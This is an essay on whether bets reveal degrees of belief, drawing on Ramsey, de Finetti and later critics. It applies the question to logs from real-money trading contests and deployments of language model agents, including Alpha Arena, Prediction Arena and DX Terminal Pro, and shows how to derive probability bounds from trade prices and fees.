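# Real-money trading by language model agents as evidence of their degrees of belief

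## What a bet can show about a degree of belief

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage. A language model agent combines such a model with software that carries out what the model writes, such as looking things up, sending messages, or placing orders. Since 2025, developers have given some of these agents real money to trade cryptocurrency and to bet on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on future events. The developers have kept logs of the orders. These logs are relevant to an old question in the philosophy of probability, which is whether bets reveal how strongly the bettor believes something.

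Suppose an agent pays 40 cents for a YES contract on whether a central bank will cut its interest rate in December. Does the agent believe a cut is more than 40% likely?

In an event contract, YES pays $1 if the event happens, NO pays $1 if it does not, and the losing side pays nothing. Settlement is the payout once the event is decided. Until then, an agent can buy at the ask, the lowest price any seller will accept, or sell at the bid, the highest price any buyer will offer. If the ask for YES is 40 cents and the bid is 38, the spread is 2 cents, and an agent that buys and immediately sells loses that amount. Selling before settlement, called an early exit, makes it harder to infer the agent's degree of belief from its trade. An agent that plans to resell at 50 cents next week needs a view on next week's price but hardly any view on whether the event will happen. We therefore assume that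 the agent holds its contract to settlement, and we ignore fees.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that epistemologists and cognitive scientists commonly model opinion this way. The textbook chapter *Probabilism* links credence to price with a short calculation. Suppose an agent's credence in a rate cut is q. A YES contract pays $1 if the cut happens and nothing otherwise, so the agent's expected payoff is q dollars. At a price of 40 cents, its expected profit in dollars is q − 0.40, which traders call the edge. The agent expects to make 15 cents a contract if its credence is 0.55 and to lose 10 cents if its credence is 0.30. An agent that cares about expected profit and buys at 40 cents therefore has a credence above 0.40.

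### Ramsey's and de Finetti's proposal

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, worked out how bets can measure degrees of belief in the 1920s and 1930s. In the version in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent believes a proposition to degree x if and only if it would buy a bet that pays £1 if the proposition is true for up to x pounds, and sell the same bet for x pounds or more. The agent's degree of belief, or credence, is the price at which it switches from buying to selling.

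De Finetti had a device for finding that price. Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, sets it out as a rule: the agent names a number p for an event, and must then accept any bet on it with

gain = c × (p − A),

where A is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and an opponent picks c after hearing p. The opponent may pick a positive or a negative number, and so decides both the size of the bet and who takes which side. Let the agent name 0.40. If the opponent picks c = −10, the agent wins $6 if the event happens and loses $4 if it does not, exactly as if it had bought ten YES contracts at 40 cents. If the opponent picks c = +10, the agent has sold the ten contracts.

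Under this rule, an agent that names a number other than its credence can expect to lose money. An agent with credence q that names p expects to gain c × (p − q). If q is 0.60 and the agent names 0.40, an opponent who picks c = +10 leaves it with an expected loss of $2. The agent can avoid an expected loss for every choice of c only by naming p = q. Some numbers even allow a guaranteed loss. An agent that names 1.2 loses money whether or not the event happens if the opponent picks a negative c. Requiring that an agent's numbers for many events never allow a guaranteed loss yields the laws of probability. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

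A market has no such rule. The agent can choose its side and the size of its bet, or stay out, so a purchase at 40 cents gives only a bound on its degree of belief. Imprecise probability, a family of theories that grew out of de Finetti's work, addresses this situation. In Cuzzolin's account, these theories allow the highest price at which an agent would buy a bet to differ from the lowest price at which it would sell. If an agent would buy YES at up to 42 cents and sell only at 58 or more, an observer learns something about its opinion, but the agent may not hold a single probability between those prices.

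According to Berkovitz, a philosopher of science at Toronto, de Finetti rejected the idea that subjective probabilities are guesses about objective ones. On de Finetti's view, a credence of 0.55 in a rate cut measures how strongly the agent expects a cut, not the agent's guess at the true chance of one. So one losing contract doesn't show that an observer measured the agent's credence wrongly.

### What the inference takes for granted

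An agent's purchase at 40 cents shows that its credence is above 0.40 only if the agent wants the money. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), imagined a Zen monk who has opinions about the world but no preferences. No price would lead him to bet, yet he still seems to have his opinions, so having a credence can't simply be a matter of being ready to bet. Ramsey pointed out that a person may also be especially eager to bet, for the excitement, or especially reluctant. A language model agent has no living expenses, and any influence money has on its orders comes from its training and instructions. If its prompt requires at least one trade a day, it will make some purchases because of that requirement.

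The agent must also value each dollar alike, and this can fail in two ways. One is that further dollars matter less to someone who already has many, which leads to risk aversion and mostly affects how much an agent buys. The other does more damage to the reading of a single purchase: a dollar may be worth more in one outcome than in the other. Take a homeowner on a hurricane coast who buys YES on a hurricane at 40 cents. Money will be worth more to her if the roof is gone. If a dollar is worth k times as much to her when the event happens as when it does not, buying at price c pays, by her own lights, whenever

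q > c / (c + k(1 − c)).

If k = 1, the simple reading holds, and buying shows a credence above 0.40. If k = 2, the threshold falls to 0.25, and if k = ½, it rises to about 0.57. She may think a hurricane unlikely and still buy, as people buy insurance.

*Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) retells an extreme case from Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb. A fair coin is about to land, and you know that if it lands heads, someone will secretly swap all the money in the bet for forgeries. Your credence in heads is one half, but you would not pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads. A similar problem arises with a contract on whether a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency will collapse, if the contract settles in that same cryptocurrency. A trader who is fairly sure of the collapse still has little reason to buy YES, because the winnings would be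 paid in the collapsed currency.

The agent also has to understand the contract. A contract on a rate cut may pay only if the cut is at least half a percentage point, or only if the bank announces it before a given date. If the agent overlooks such a condition, its order reflects its credence in a different proposition from the one that settles the bet. A bet cannot elicit a probability for an event that nobody can ever verify, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* put it, and the betting account is at best incomplete for such events. Prediction markets mostly avoid this problem by tying settlement to a named source, but the order then concerns what that source will report.

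### When the offer changes the belief

The last assumption is that offering a bet does not change the belief it is meant to measure. Ramsey doubted this, and compared proposing a bet to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which disturbs the field. Rabinowicz and Eriksson make this interference central to their case against the betting account. They think the other objections show only that bets fail to represent credences in particular situations, while interference is a more fundamental problem.

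Some of the interference between a bet and the belief it is meant to measure is causal. Someone may be confident that she will fall asleep tonight, but not if she has money on it, because trying to sleep keeps her awake. Where the bettor controls the outcome, the odds can stop mattering altogether, a point Rabinowicz and Eriksson take from Wolfgang Spohn. For example, an agent might be able to buy contracts at 40 cents that pay $1 if it publishes a report by Friday. With a thousand contracts it stands to gain $600, so it may well buy them and publish. With one contract it stands to gain 60 cents, and may not bother. The price is the same in both cases, so it can't reveal the agent's credence. Defenders of the betting account can avoid this problem by supposing that the agent forgets its bets before it acts. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find that a heavy idealisation to rest an account of belief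 on, and for people it is, but such forgetting is normal for a language model that starts each session with no memory of its earlier orders.

The rest of the interference is evidential, and it is common in markets. An offer from someone who may know more than you is a reason to change your credence. Suppose your credence is 0.50. If a stranger offers to sell you YES at 50 cents, you wonder what he knows, drop to 0.45, and decline. If he had offered to buy from you at 50 cents, you would have risen to 0.55 and declined again. There is then no single price at which you would take whichever side was offered, and so no betting rate to identify with your credence. De Finetti's device has the same problem: if a bookmaker insists that you agree to a price before learning which side you will get, you may refuse your own odds without having changed your credence. An agent also gets evidence when someone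 accepts its own offer. If its standing order to buy at 40 cents is filled, it learns that somebody was willing to sell at that price.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson say, roughly, that a bet on a proposition is acceptable when its price is no higher than the agent's credence, given the opportunity to bet, that the proposition would be true if the agent made the bet. This credence equals the agent's ordinary credence in the proposition only when neither the bet nor the opportunity to make it affects how likely the agent thinks the proposition is.

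How much this matters depends on which credence one wants to measure. Bradley and Leitgeb answered that the credence relevant to action is the one the agent has after hearing the offer, and that the bet does match it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that people who use bets to elicit opinions want the opinion as it was before the offer. The same distinction applies to trading logs. Suppose an agent would have given a rate cut a probability of 0.55, but sees an ask of 40 cents, lowers its estimate to 0.45 and buys. The purchase is evidence of the credence behind the order, but it doesn't show whether the model had an opinion of its own before it saw the market. This problem is easier to handle on an exchange than when a stranger offers a bet, because the ask is open to everyone. The opportunity to trade therefore gives the agent little information beyond the price itself, and a log can record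 the price the agent saw.

### Evidence instead of definition

A common response to all of this is to stop identifying credences with betting behaviour but still use bets to measure credences under suitable conditions. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this measurement view in Richard Jeffrey and probably in Ramsey, who thought the method "fundamentally sound" but inexact. De Finetti wavered between the two views. Betting is usually compared to a thermometer, which is useful within a certain range even though it fails outside it.

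One objection to comparing a bet to a thermometer is that a thermometer has a known range of reliability and a bet has none, because an offer can carry evidence that disturbs a bet on any proposition. That seems right as a point about propositions, but it is less damaging when reading a particular log. The setting varies from bet to bet, and it can be described: who made the offer, what the agent saw, whether the agent could affect the outcome, and what it was told to aim for. A purchase at 40 cents is fallible evidence of a credence above 0.40 when the setting is well described, and much weaker evidence when it is not.

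Their own suggestion is to understand a belief as a state that both tracks the truth and guides behaviour. Betting is one of the many behaviours it guides. This standard is stricter than the betting account's, since a state that guided an agent's bets but did not respond to evidence would not count as a belief.

### Why the question arises for language models

A language model computes probabilities at every step, and one can also ask it how confident it is, so using bets to infer its degrees of belief might seem odd.

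A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, given the text so far. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that these are the wrong kind of probability to be degrees of belief, because they measure how likely a token is to come next, not how strongly anyone believes a proposition. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) shows how far the two can differ. An ideal believer should give the same probability to two sentences that express the same proposition, but a model can give them different probabilities because its distribution is over strings. The model's probabilities for a sentence and its negation also add up to less than 1, because it spreads some probability over all the other strings it might produce.

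Hofweber and colleagues try to build a credence out of token probabilities all the same. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model, add up the probability of every way of assenting, add up the probability of every way of dissenting, and take

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent).

If a model gives 0.30 to "yes" and its variants, 0.20 to "no" and its variants, and 0.50 to evasions, its measured credence is 0.60. The measure has the advantage of applying to any proposition. But Hofweber and colleagues caution that it captures only revealed belief, the belief that shows in answers, and that it would fail for a model that could answer contrary to what it believed.

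A stated probability, the number a model gives when asked how likely an event is, may not reveal its degree of belief. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being 99% confident that Paris is in France from believing that there is a 99% chance that it is, and a stated probability seems more like the second. Training also shapes the number a model states. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to give answers that human raters prefer, which shifts its token probabilities from those that fit the original text to those that earn a higher reward. Hofweber and colleagues think this tuning can give a model beliefs in the first place if it rewards truthfulness, but they grant that it may actually reward what raters take to be true. In either case, a model may say "about 60%" because raters liked such replies, without having a corresponding degree of belief that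 would lead it to act.

Orders are of interest because they can be compared with what an agent says. If an agent states a probability of 60% but declines to buy at 40 cents, the discrepancy needs explaining. But a language model's order is also text. The model produces "buy 100 YES at 0.40" token by token, just as it produces "about 60%", and training has shaped both. The order has different consequences from the stated probability, but evidence is needed to show whether those consequences make any difference to the model.

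### Three claims that need separate support

Someone who says that an agent's trades reveal its probabilities may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the orders fit some probabilities, meaning that they make sense under at least one assignment of probabilities, together with stated assumptions about what the agent is after. Such an assignment yields the implied probability, the number or range that one infers from a trade. The implied probability depends heavily on the assumptions. In the hurricane formula, a very large k brings the threshold close to 0 and a very small k brings it close to 1, so if one may choose k freely, a single purchase at 40 cents rules out no credence between 0 and 1. Even a ten-line program can produce many orders that fit well. If it buys every contract under 50 cents, it trades just like someone whose credence in everything is one half.

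A stronger claim is that the probabilities are stable. The same agent with the same information should show much the same probability when the question is reworded, when the offer is a NO contract instead of a YES, or when the ask is 60 cents and the agent should not buy. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a purchase on one run and none on the next. Rabinowicz and Eriksson consider it more plausible to tie credences to dispositions to bet than to actual bets, but a trading log records only actual bets. A researcher can do little about that with a human trader, but can rerun a language model from the same prompt with only the price changed and see what it would have done.

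The strongest claim is that the model holds these probabilities as credences. The ten-line program is perfectly stable but has no beliefs. On the view that beliefs both track truth and guide action, it lacks a state that responds to evidence about each event and has effects outside the trading account, such as on the system's answers to questions or its advice to others. Trading records can count for or against such a state but can't establish it alone, especially when software around the model has influenced the orders. Incoherent orders would not refute it either. Hofweber and colleagues' definition doesn't require assent to a negation to match dissent from the original statement; they treat that as a norm of rationality, which a believer can break.

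## Which language models have traded real money, and what was recorded

A purchase is easiest to interpret as evidence of belief when the contract pays out on a definite event, the log shows the price the agent saw, and the agent meant to hold to settlement. Most documented real-money trading by language models has not involved contracts on definite events. In Alpha Arena, the best-known contest, models bet on the prices of cryptocurrencies and later of US technology stocks. In DX Terminal Pro, by far the largest deployment, several thousand agents traded novelty cryptocurrencies for their owners. The agents in Prediction Arena bought event contracts, such as the one on a December rate cut, but only six of them had real money, and most of the positions they held to the end were bets on the weather.

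### Betting on cryptocurrency prices

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season of Alpha Arena, which ran from mid-October to early November 2025. Nof1, an American AI research start-up, gave $10,000 each to two Chinese models (DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen3-Max) and four American ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). It told each model to make as much profit as possible, and nobody intervened while they traded.

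The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. A perpetual future follows the price of a coin and has no expiry date. A trader can gain from a price rise by going long or from a fall by going short. Leverage lets a trader hold a position much larger than the cash behind it. At 20 times leverage, a trader with $1,000 can hold $20,000 of bitcoin, and a 5% fall in the price wipes out the $1,000. The profit or loss depends on how far the price has moved when the trader closes the position, not on a yes-or-no outcome.

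Every two to three minutes, software sent each model a prompt with recent prices, trading volumes, some standard technical indicators and the state of its account. The model could open a long position, open a short one, hold, or close. It received no news and could not search the web. The prompt listed the model's open positions but not its earlier decisions, and the model could not add to an open position or partly close it. All six models received the same instructions, and all but Qwen3-Max ran at their highest reasoning setting.

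One trade that Nof1 published in full shows what the log contains. On the morning of October 19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $10,258.87, and the prompt listed bitcoin at $107,982.50. The model reviewed each coin in writing and ordered 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage. The order included a profit target of $111,000, a stop-loss of $106,361 (the price at which software would close the position at a loss), a condition that would void the plan, a short justification, and a confidence of 0.72. It went through at $108,026, so an account of about $10,000 held about $67,000 of bitcoin. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the software prompted the model 443 times, and the model held every time. The position closed automatically when bitcoin crossed the target.

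The 0.72 is a confidence score that Nof1 asked the model to give on a scale from 0 to 1. Nof1's post does not tie the score to an event, such as bitcoin reaching $111,000 before it falls to $106,361, so it is unclear what credence the score represents. The system prompt, the standing instructions that every model received, might define it, but Nof1 had not published the prompt when it described the season.

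The sample trade is evidence against reading the score as the chance of reaching the target. Shortly before the exit, bitcoin stood at $110,857.50, less than $143 below the target and nearly $4,500 above the stop-loss. The chance of reaching the target before the stop-loss must have risen considerably since the purchase, yet the model output 0.72 again. The model may have copied the old score, which the prompt listed next to the position.

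To stop the models from trading too often, Nof1 told them to tie position size to conviction and to this same score, so the score is not independent of the size of the bet either. The company found that Qwen3-Max routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and that the scores seemed to have little to do with how well a model traded.

Outsiders can check each Alpha Arena trade against the public record kept by Hyperliquid, the exchange. The contest's website also showed the models' replies and the prompts that carried the market data, so a researcher can see the information a model was given before it placed an order, except for the system prompt, which was not published.

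### The final balances, and the season that followed

Published accounts of the first season differ on how much the losing models lost. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the balances that Jay Azhang, the company's founder, shared when the season ended, and adds that the figures on the tournament's website were worse. A later article, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), gives percentage returns that match the founder's balances for only two of the six models.

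| Model | Founder's balance, from ForkLog | Return this implies | Return in Sina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22.3% | +22.32% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% | +4.89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% | −30.81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% | −56.71% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −57.9% | −45.3% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% | −62.66% |

The two profitable results are secure, since Malik (2025) reported the same returns on November 4 in *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models*. The reported figures for the four losses differ by 4 to 13 percentage points, and Gemini and Grok swap places in the ranking. Sina's figures are better than the founder's for Claude and Grok and add up to a slightly larger total ($43,173 against $42,298), so they are probably not just the worse ones from the website.

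The accounts may have been read at different moments. A leveraged account can move by hundreds of dollars in an hour, while one that holds only cash doesn't change. That would explain why two balances match and four don't, but this is a guess. The founder's balances are the closest to an official result, and anyone who needs exact figures would need to rebuild them from the exchange's records. In both sets of figures, two models made money, four lost at least 30%, and the six together lost a little under 30% of their $60,000.

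These results are weak evidence of the models' skill. DeepSeek was at one point more than $13,000 ahead, according to ForkLog, but finished $489 ahead. The season lasted 17 days, the market changed direction partway through, and Sina notes that there was no comparison with holding bitcoin. The models differed more clearly in their habits than in their abilities. Qwen3-Max made 43 trades and held no position for most of the season, whereas Gemini made 238 trades and paid fees on all of them. Sina also gives the season's leverage limit as 20 times, so Claude's bitcoin order was at the maximum. The order therefore gives only a lower bound on the leverage Claude would have chosen without a limit.

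The next season, numbered 1.5, moved from coins to stocks. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, dates the season's launch to November 19, 2025. It ran for about two weeks with eight models, among them Grok 4.20, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2. According to Sina, the models traded tokens that follow the prices of six technology companies, including Tesla and Nvidia, and of the Nasdaq-100 index, rather than actual shares. Each model competed in four contests at once with a separate $10,000 in each, for a total of $320,000 across all models. One contest was a baseline, one imposed strict stop-losses, one showed the models their rivals' balances and rankings, and one lifted the limits on leverage.

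The models together lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. ForkLog reports that Grok 4.20 gained 12% overall and made a profit in all four contests. If both counts refer to the same closing date, only two of the other seven models' 28 results were profitable. In the contest where models could see their rivals' results, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 from the same prompt.

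People could also bet on the season. Struct lists an event contract on which model would win, with 199 traders and about $31,000 in volume. The contract was to settle on the contest's leaderboard, which may not show which account actually held the most money, since the first season's balances conflicted.

The archive from Season 1.5 may be more useful than its rankings for studying beliefs. Sina reports that the company let outsiders examine the original prompts, the models' reasoning and their orders. Four versions of the instructions ran side by side, so readers can also compare the same model under different rules. According to Sina, a second full season had not started by late November 2026, so Alpha Arena has no results for models newer than those of late 2025.

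Other contests had similar results. Jim Moran, who writes the blog *Flat Circle*, tracked 11 of them, and Business Standard reports that at least one model made money in every contest, but that the median model made money in only two. When six or eight accounts take large risks for a few weeks, one of them will often finish ahead by luck, so winning is poor evidence that a model's beliefs were accurate.

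### Contracts that settle on an event

The experiment in *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the cases Ramsey and de Finetti had in mind. Arcada Labs ran six models on Kalshi, an exchange for event contracts, for 57 days from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Each model had $10,000 and chose from the same 29 series of contracts, covering financial markets, cryptocurrency, weather, politics, entertainment, sports and AI.

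The agents worked in cycles of 15 to 45 minutes. At the start of each cycle, software fetched the current prices and paid out any settled contracts. The agent then received the bid and ask for each contract, the settlement rules, its own positions, and a summary of its recent wins and losses. It could search the web, keep notes from one cycle to the next, and trade. It could not put more than 15% of its account into one market.

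Arcada Labs also told the agents to estimate the true probability of the event, check which side of the contract would win, calculate the expected profit after fees, and trade only if it was positive. An agent that followed these instructions would buy a contract only if it put the probability of winning above the price, as the simple reading of a purchase assumes. The instructions give the agent a motive to seek profit, which a language model might otherwise lack, but they also make whoever wrote the prompt partly responsible for the agent's good betting.

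The prompt also allowed agents to make money by buying a contract, waiting for its price to move, and selling before settlement. Depending on the model, agents exited between 51% and 83% of their positions early. The six models made 2,916 trades, and 700 positions reached settlement. The price and side of a purchase therefore don't show whether the agent was betting on the event or on a resale. The agent's written reasoning might show this, if it accurately describes why the agent bought.

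Kalshi's method of closing positions makes the log easy to misread. An agent exits a YES contract by buying a NO contract, and the exchange cancels the pair and pays out $1. For example, an agent that buys YES at 40 cents and later buys NO at 45 cents has paid 85 cents for a dollar and made 15 cents. Someone who saw only the second order would take it for a bet against the event and infer a credence in the event below 55%, but the agent may just have been taking its profit. To interpret an order, a reader has to know what the agent already held.

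Missing trades are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report that the exchange frequently rejected the agents' orders because nobody was offering contracts at the price they wanted. An agent with no position in a market may have seen no bargain, or it may have tried to buy and failed. The agents also based their decisions on prices from the start of a cycle, and the market could move before their orders arrived. The price an agent saw is the relevant one for inferring its credence. The price it paid can differ by a cent or two, which matters when the agent's edge is small.

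All six models lost money. A position counts as a win in this table if it was profitable at settlement.

| Model | Trades | Return | Settlement win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | 424 | −20.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 15.4% |

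A model's win rate depends heavily on the prices of the contracts it bought, so judging the accuracy of its beliefs requires comparing each position's result with the price paid. A trader who buys ten different contracts at 20 cents and wins three spends $2 and collects $3, while a trader who buys ten at 80 cents and wins seven spends $8 and collects $7, so the trader with the lower win rate made better bets. Zhang and colleagues compare one win rate with a "random 50% baseline", but that baseline would be right only if the contracts cost about 50 cents each.

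The 700 settled positions also contain less information than 700 positions on varied subjects would. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were in weather markets, because Kalshi's temperature contracts settle within a day or so and most other contracts take longer. Weather markets have some advantages as a test of belief, because an agent can't affect the temperature, the outcome is public, and a dollar is worth about the same to the agent whatever the temperature. But these records are mostly evidence of what the models thought about the weather in a few cities. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which had the most varied record, had only 15 settled positions in politics.

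Many of those positions also won or lost together. On February 11, the Grok 4.20 account fell from $10,195.81 to $9,278.80 in about five and a half hours as several related positions settled against it. A researcher who treated these positions as separate tests of the model's beliefs might count one mistake several times.

Grok 4.20's results also show that a single return reveals little. In an earlier 23-day run, under the name "mystery-model-alpha", it made 10.9% on Kalshi, the only real-money run there that Arcada Labs recorded as profitable. It won 55.2% of its settled positions, gaining an average of $63.89 when it was right and losing an average of $3.23 when it was wrong. At that win rate and those averages, a little over 30 settled positions would produce the entire $1,090 profit. In the longer run, it won nearly as often (51.9%) but lost a fifth of its money.

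From February 9, all six models also had real money on Polymarket, another exchange. Five of them traded there and lost much less. Four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, joined for the last three days, but with simulated money.

Arcada Labs logged the market, side, quantity, price and profit for each trade, and the agent's full reasoning, web searches, notes and attempts to use tools for each cycle. The log has no separate field for the agent's probability. The procedure told agents to work one out before betting on an outcome, so the probabilities should be in the reasoning, but someone would have to extract them. Zhang and colleagues publish win rates, returns and other summaries, and leave a study of the agents' calibration for later work.

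### One model in thousands of accounts

DX Terminal Pro gave one model thousands of different instructions, whereas Alpha Arena and Prediction Arena gave several models the same ones. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day event, apparently in early 2026, in which 3,505 people put their own ether into accounts that agents managed. Every agent ran on the same version of Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters. The owners could set five sliders, for things like trade size and appetite for risk, and write instructions in plain language. They could pause an agent or withdraw money it had not invested, but only the agent could choose an ordinary trade.

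The agents traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly for the joke or the excitement and that have little else to support their price. Software called each agent 12 to 15 times an hour, and each time the agent had to either buy, sell, or observe. The event produced about 7.5 million calls and $20 million in trading volume.

Roughly 300,000 of those calls, or about one in 25, led to an action on the blockchain. In nearly all the rest, the agent looked at the market and did nothing, but the log still includes its prompt and reasoning. Prediction markets rarely provide such records of decisions not to trade. A purchase shows that the agent found the price low enough, and a decision not to buy could help show which prices it found too high. In this market, though, fees make decisions not to buy harder to interpret. Each trade cost 2.3%, so an agent that bought a coin and sold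 it at the same price lost about 4.5%. An agent could therefore have expected a coin to rise by 3% and still been right not to buy it.

A bigger obstacle is that most of the trades were not bets on a particular proposition. A memecoin has no payout tied to an event, so buying one shows only that the agent expects someone to pay more for it later, or that its owner wants it to act as if it does. Holding a failing coin was a little closer to holding an event contract, because from time to time the organisers eliminated the coin with the lowest total value and paid its holders compensation from a reserve. Such a holding was partly a bet on the coin's elimination, but the payment was not fixed in advance like the $1 of an event contract, so these positions don't give a clean probability either.

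Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of valid transactions settled, meaning that the trades went through on the blockchain, not that an event contract paid out or that the owner made a profit. In the most successful group of active owners they compare, 41% finished ahead after fees. The 87 owners in that group used the sliders and written strategies but never the chat.

The record links each owner's settings to the prompt, the model's reasoning, the order, the software checks on the order, and the result on the blockchain. The transactions and the owners' settings are public, and the organisers provide a dashboard for searching the blockchain data. The measurements of prompts and reasoning come from the organisers' own logs. The design is valuable for studying whether a model has stable credences of its own, because the model stayed the same while its instructions changed. However, it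 is hard to attribute a single order to the model, since the owner's sliders and strategy helped shape it.

### Choosing a record

The settled positions in Prediction Arena are the best evidence of agents' credences about real events. An analyst would keep the purchases that opened a position, exclude those that closed one, and check the reasoning to see whether the agent was betting on the outcome or on the price. Alpha Arena is easier for an outsider to examine and suits questions about how a model's stated confidence relates to the size of its bets, though that confidence is not the probability of a particular event. DX Terminal Pro is most useful for studying how much one model's orders change with its instructions, and decisions not to trade.

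| Record | Event contracts | Order-level data | Reasoning | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, Season 1 | No: perpetual futures | Yes, and outsiders can check trades on the exchange | Yes, on the contest's website | A confidence score from 0 to 1, not tied to an event |
| Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 | No: tokens that follow stock prices | Yes, in a public archive according to Sina | Yes, in the same archive | None reported |
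| Prediction Arena | Yes | Yes, in Arcada's logs; the paper gives summaries | Yes, in Arcada's logs | No separate field; the prompt asked for an estimate, so the reasoning may contain one |
| DX Terminal Pro | No: memecoins | Yes, with transactions public on the blockchain | Yes, in the organisers' logs | No separate field |

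## Reading a probability from the price and side of a trade

An agent with no position in a market can buy YES, buy NO, or not trade. If it wants to maximize expected profit and will hold anything it buys to settlement, each choice implies limits on its credence. Let p be its credence that the event will happen, and let a be the ask for YES, b the ask for NO, and c the fee per contract, in dollars.

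A YES contract costs a + c and pays $1 with probability p, so its expected profit is p − a − c. The agent buys YES only if this is at least zero, which means

p ≥ a + c.

A NO contract costs b + c and pays $1 with probability 1 − p, so the agent buys NO only if

p ≤ 1 − b − c.

If the agent buys neither, its credence lies between the two cut-offs:

1 − b − c ≤ p ≤ a + c.

Suppose a contract on a December rate cut has an ask of 52 cents for YES and 51 cents for NO, with a 2-cent fee on either purchase. An agent that buys YES has a credence of at least 0.54 in the cut, and an agent that buys NO has a credence of at most 0.47. An agent that does nothing has a credence between 0.47 and 0.54. The interval is 7 points wide because the two asks add up to 3 cents more than a dollar and the two fees add another 4 cents.

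A purchase sets much looser limits on the agent's credence. An agent that pays 52 cents may be 55% or 95% sure of a cut. Rerunning the model at other prices narrows the range. If the agent buys at 52 and 57 cents but not at 62, its credence is between 0.59 and 0.64, provided the new prices don't change it.

### Risk aversion, learning from the price, and fees

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out the same rule for human traders, leaving out fees. He also considered risk-averse traders. They may put in less money, but they still buy YES only if their credence is above the price, so the side of a trade is safer evidence of credence than its size.

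Manski also allowed traders to learn from the price. If a trader's new credence is a weighted average of its old one and the price, both credences are on the same side of the price, so buying YES still shows that the old credence was above the price. With fees, the old credence must be a little further above the price. An agent that gives equal weight to its own opinion and a 52-cent ask must start at 0.56 or higher to reach the cut-off of 0.54.

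His main conclusion was that a market price is not the traders' average credence. In his model, a price of 75 cents is compatible with an average from about 56% to 94%. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* replies that in a broad class of models the price is usually close to the average. Both results concern the average across traders, so neither gives the credence of a single agent that bought in the market.

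The fee depends on the exchange, the price and the date. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), a simulator that replays Kalshi's order data, sets the fee at 0.07 × price × (1 − price) for an order that trades immediately, and at a quarter of that for an order that waits for a counterparty. At 50 cents, these fees are 1.75 and 0.44 cents. With the immediate fee, the cut-offs in the rate-cut example become about 0.537 and 0.473. InGame (2026), a trade publication, lists a flat fee of 2 cents a contract at the broker Robinhood. According to Oddpool, a site about prediction markets, Polymarket charged almost nothing until March 30, 2026, so c was close to zero for the Prediction Arena agents that traded there in February and early March.

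An agent may also ignore the fee. Nof1 found in early test runs for Alpha Arena that its models traded too often for small gains, which the fees wiped out. An agent that ignores the 2-cent fee will buy YES at 52 cents with a credence of 0.53. Unless the agent mentions the fee in its reasoning, 0.52 is a safer lower bound on its credence than 0.54.

### Where the simple reading fails

One real order shows several of the difficulties. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Raven-Agent, which traded with real money on Polymarket. A language model estimates the probabilities, and conventional software decides which contracts to buy. On March 20, 2026, the agent looked at whether crude oil would hit $100 by the end of the month. NO was priced at 34.6 cents. The agent put its probability at 82% and proposed to buy it for at most that price.

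With no fee, that order implies a credence in YES of at most 0.654. The agent's stated probability for YES was 0.18, so the bound is correct but loose. The order adds little evidence beyond the stated probability, since software produced the order from it.

The agent took the price of 34.6 cents from a market snapshot, and it warned in its notes that the best prices in the order book disagreed with that snapshot. As with the cycle-start prices in Prediction Arena, the bound should come from the price the agent saw. If the prompt showed YES at 52 cents and the order filled at 57, the purchase shows a credence of at least 0.54, not 0.59. A price limit on the order avoids this problem because it gives the most the agent was willing to pay. The model can also misread the prompt. Nof1 at first listed market data from newest to oldest, and several models read it as oldest to newest, even though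 the prompt explained the sequence.

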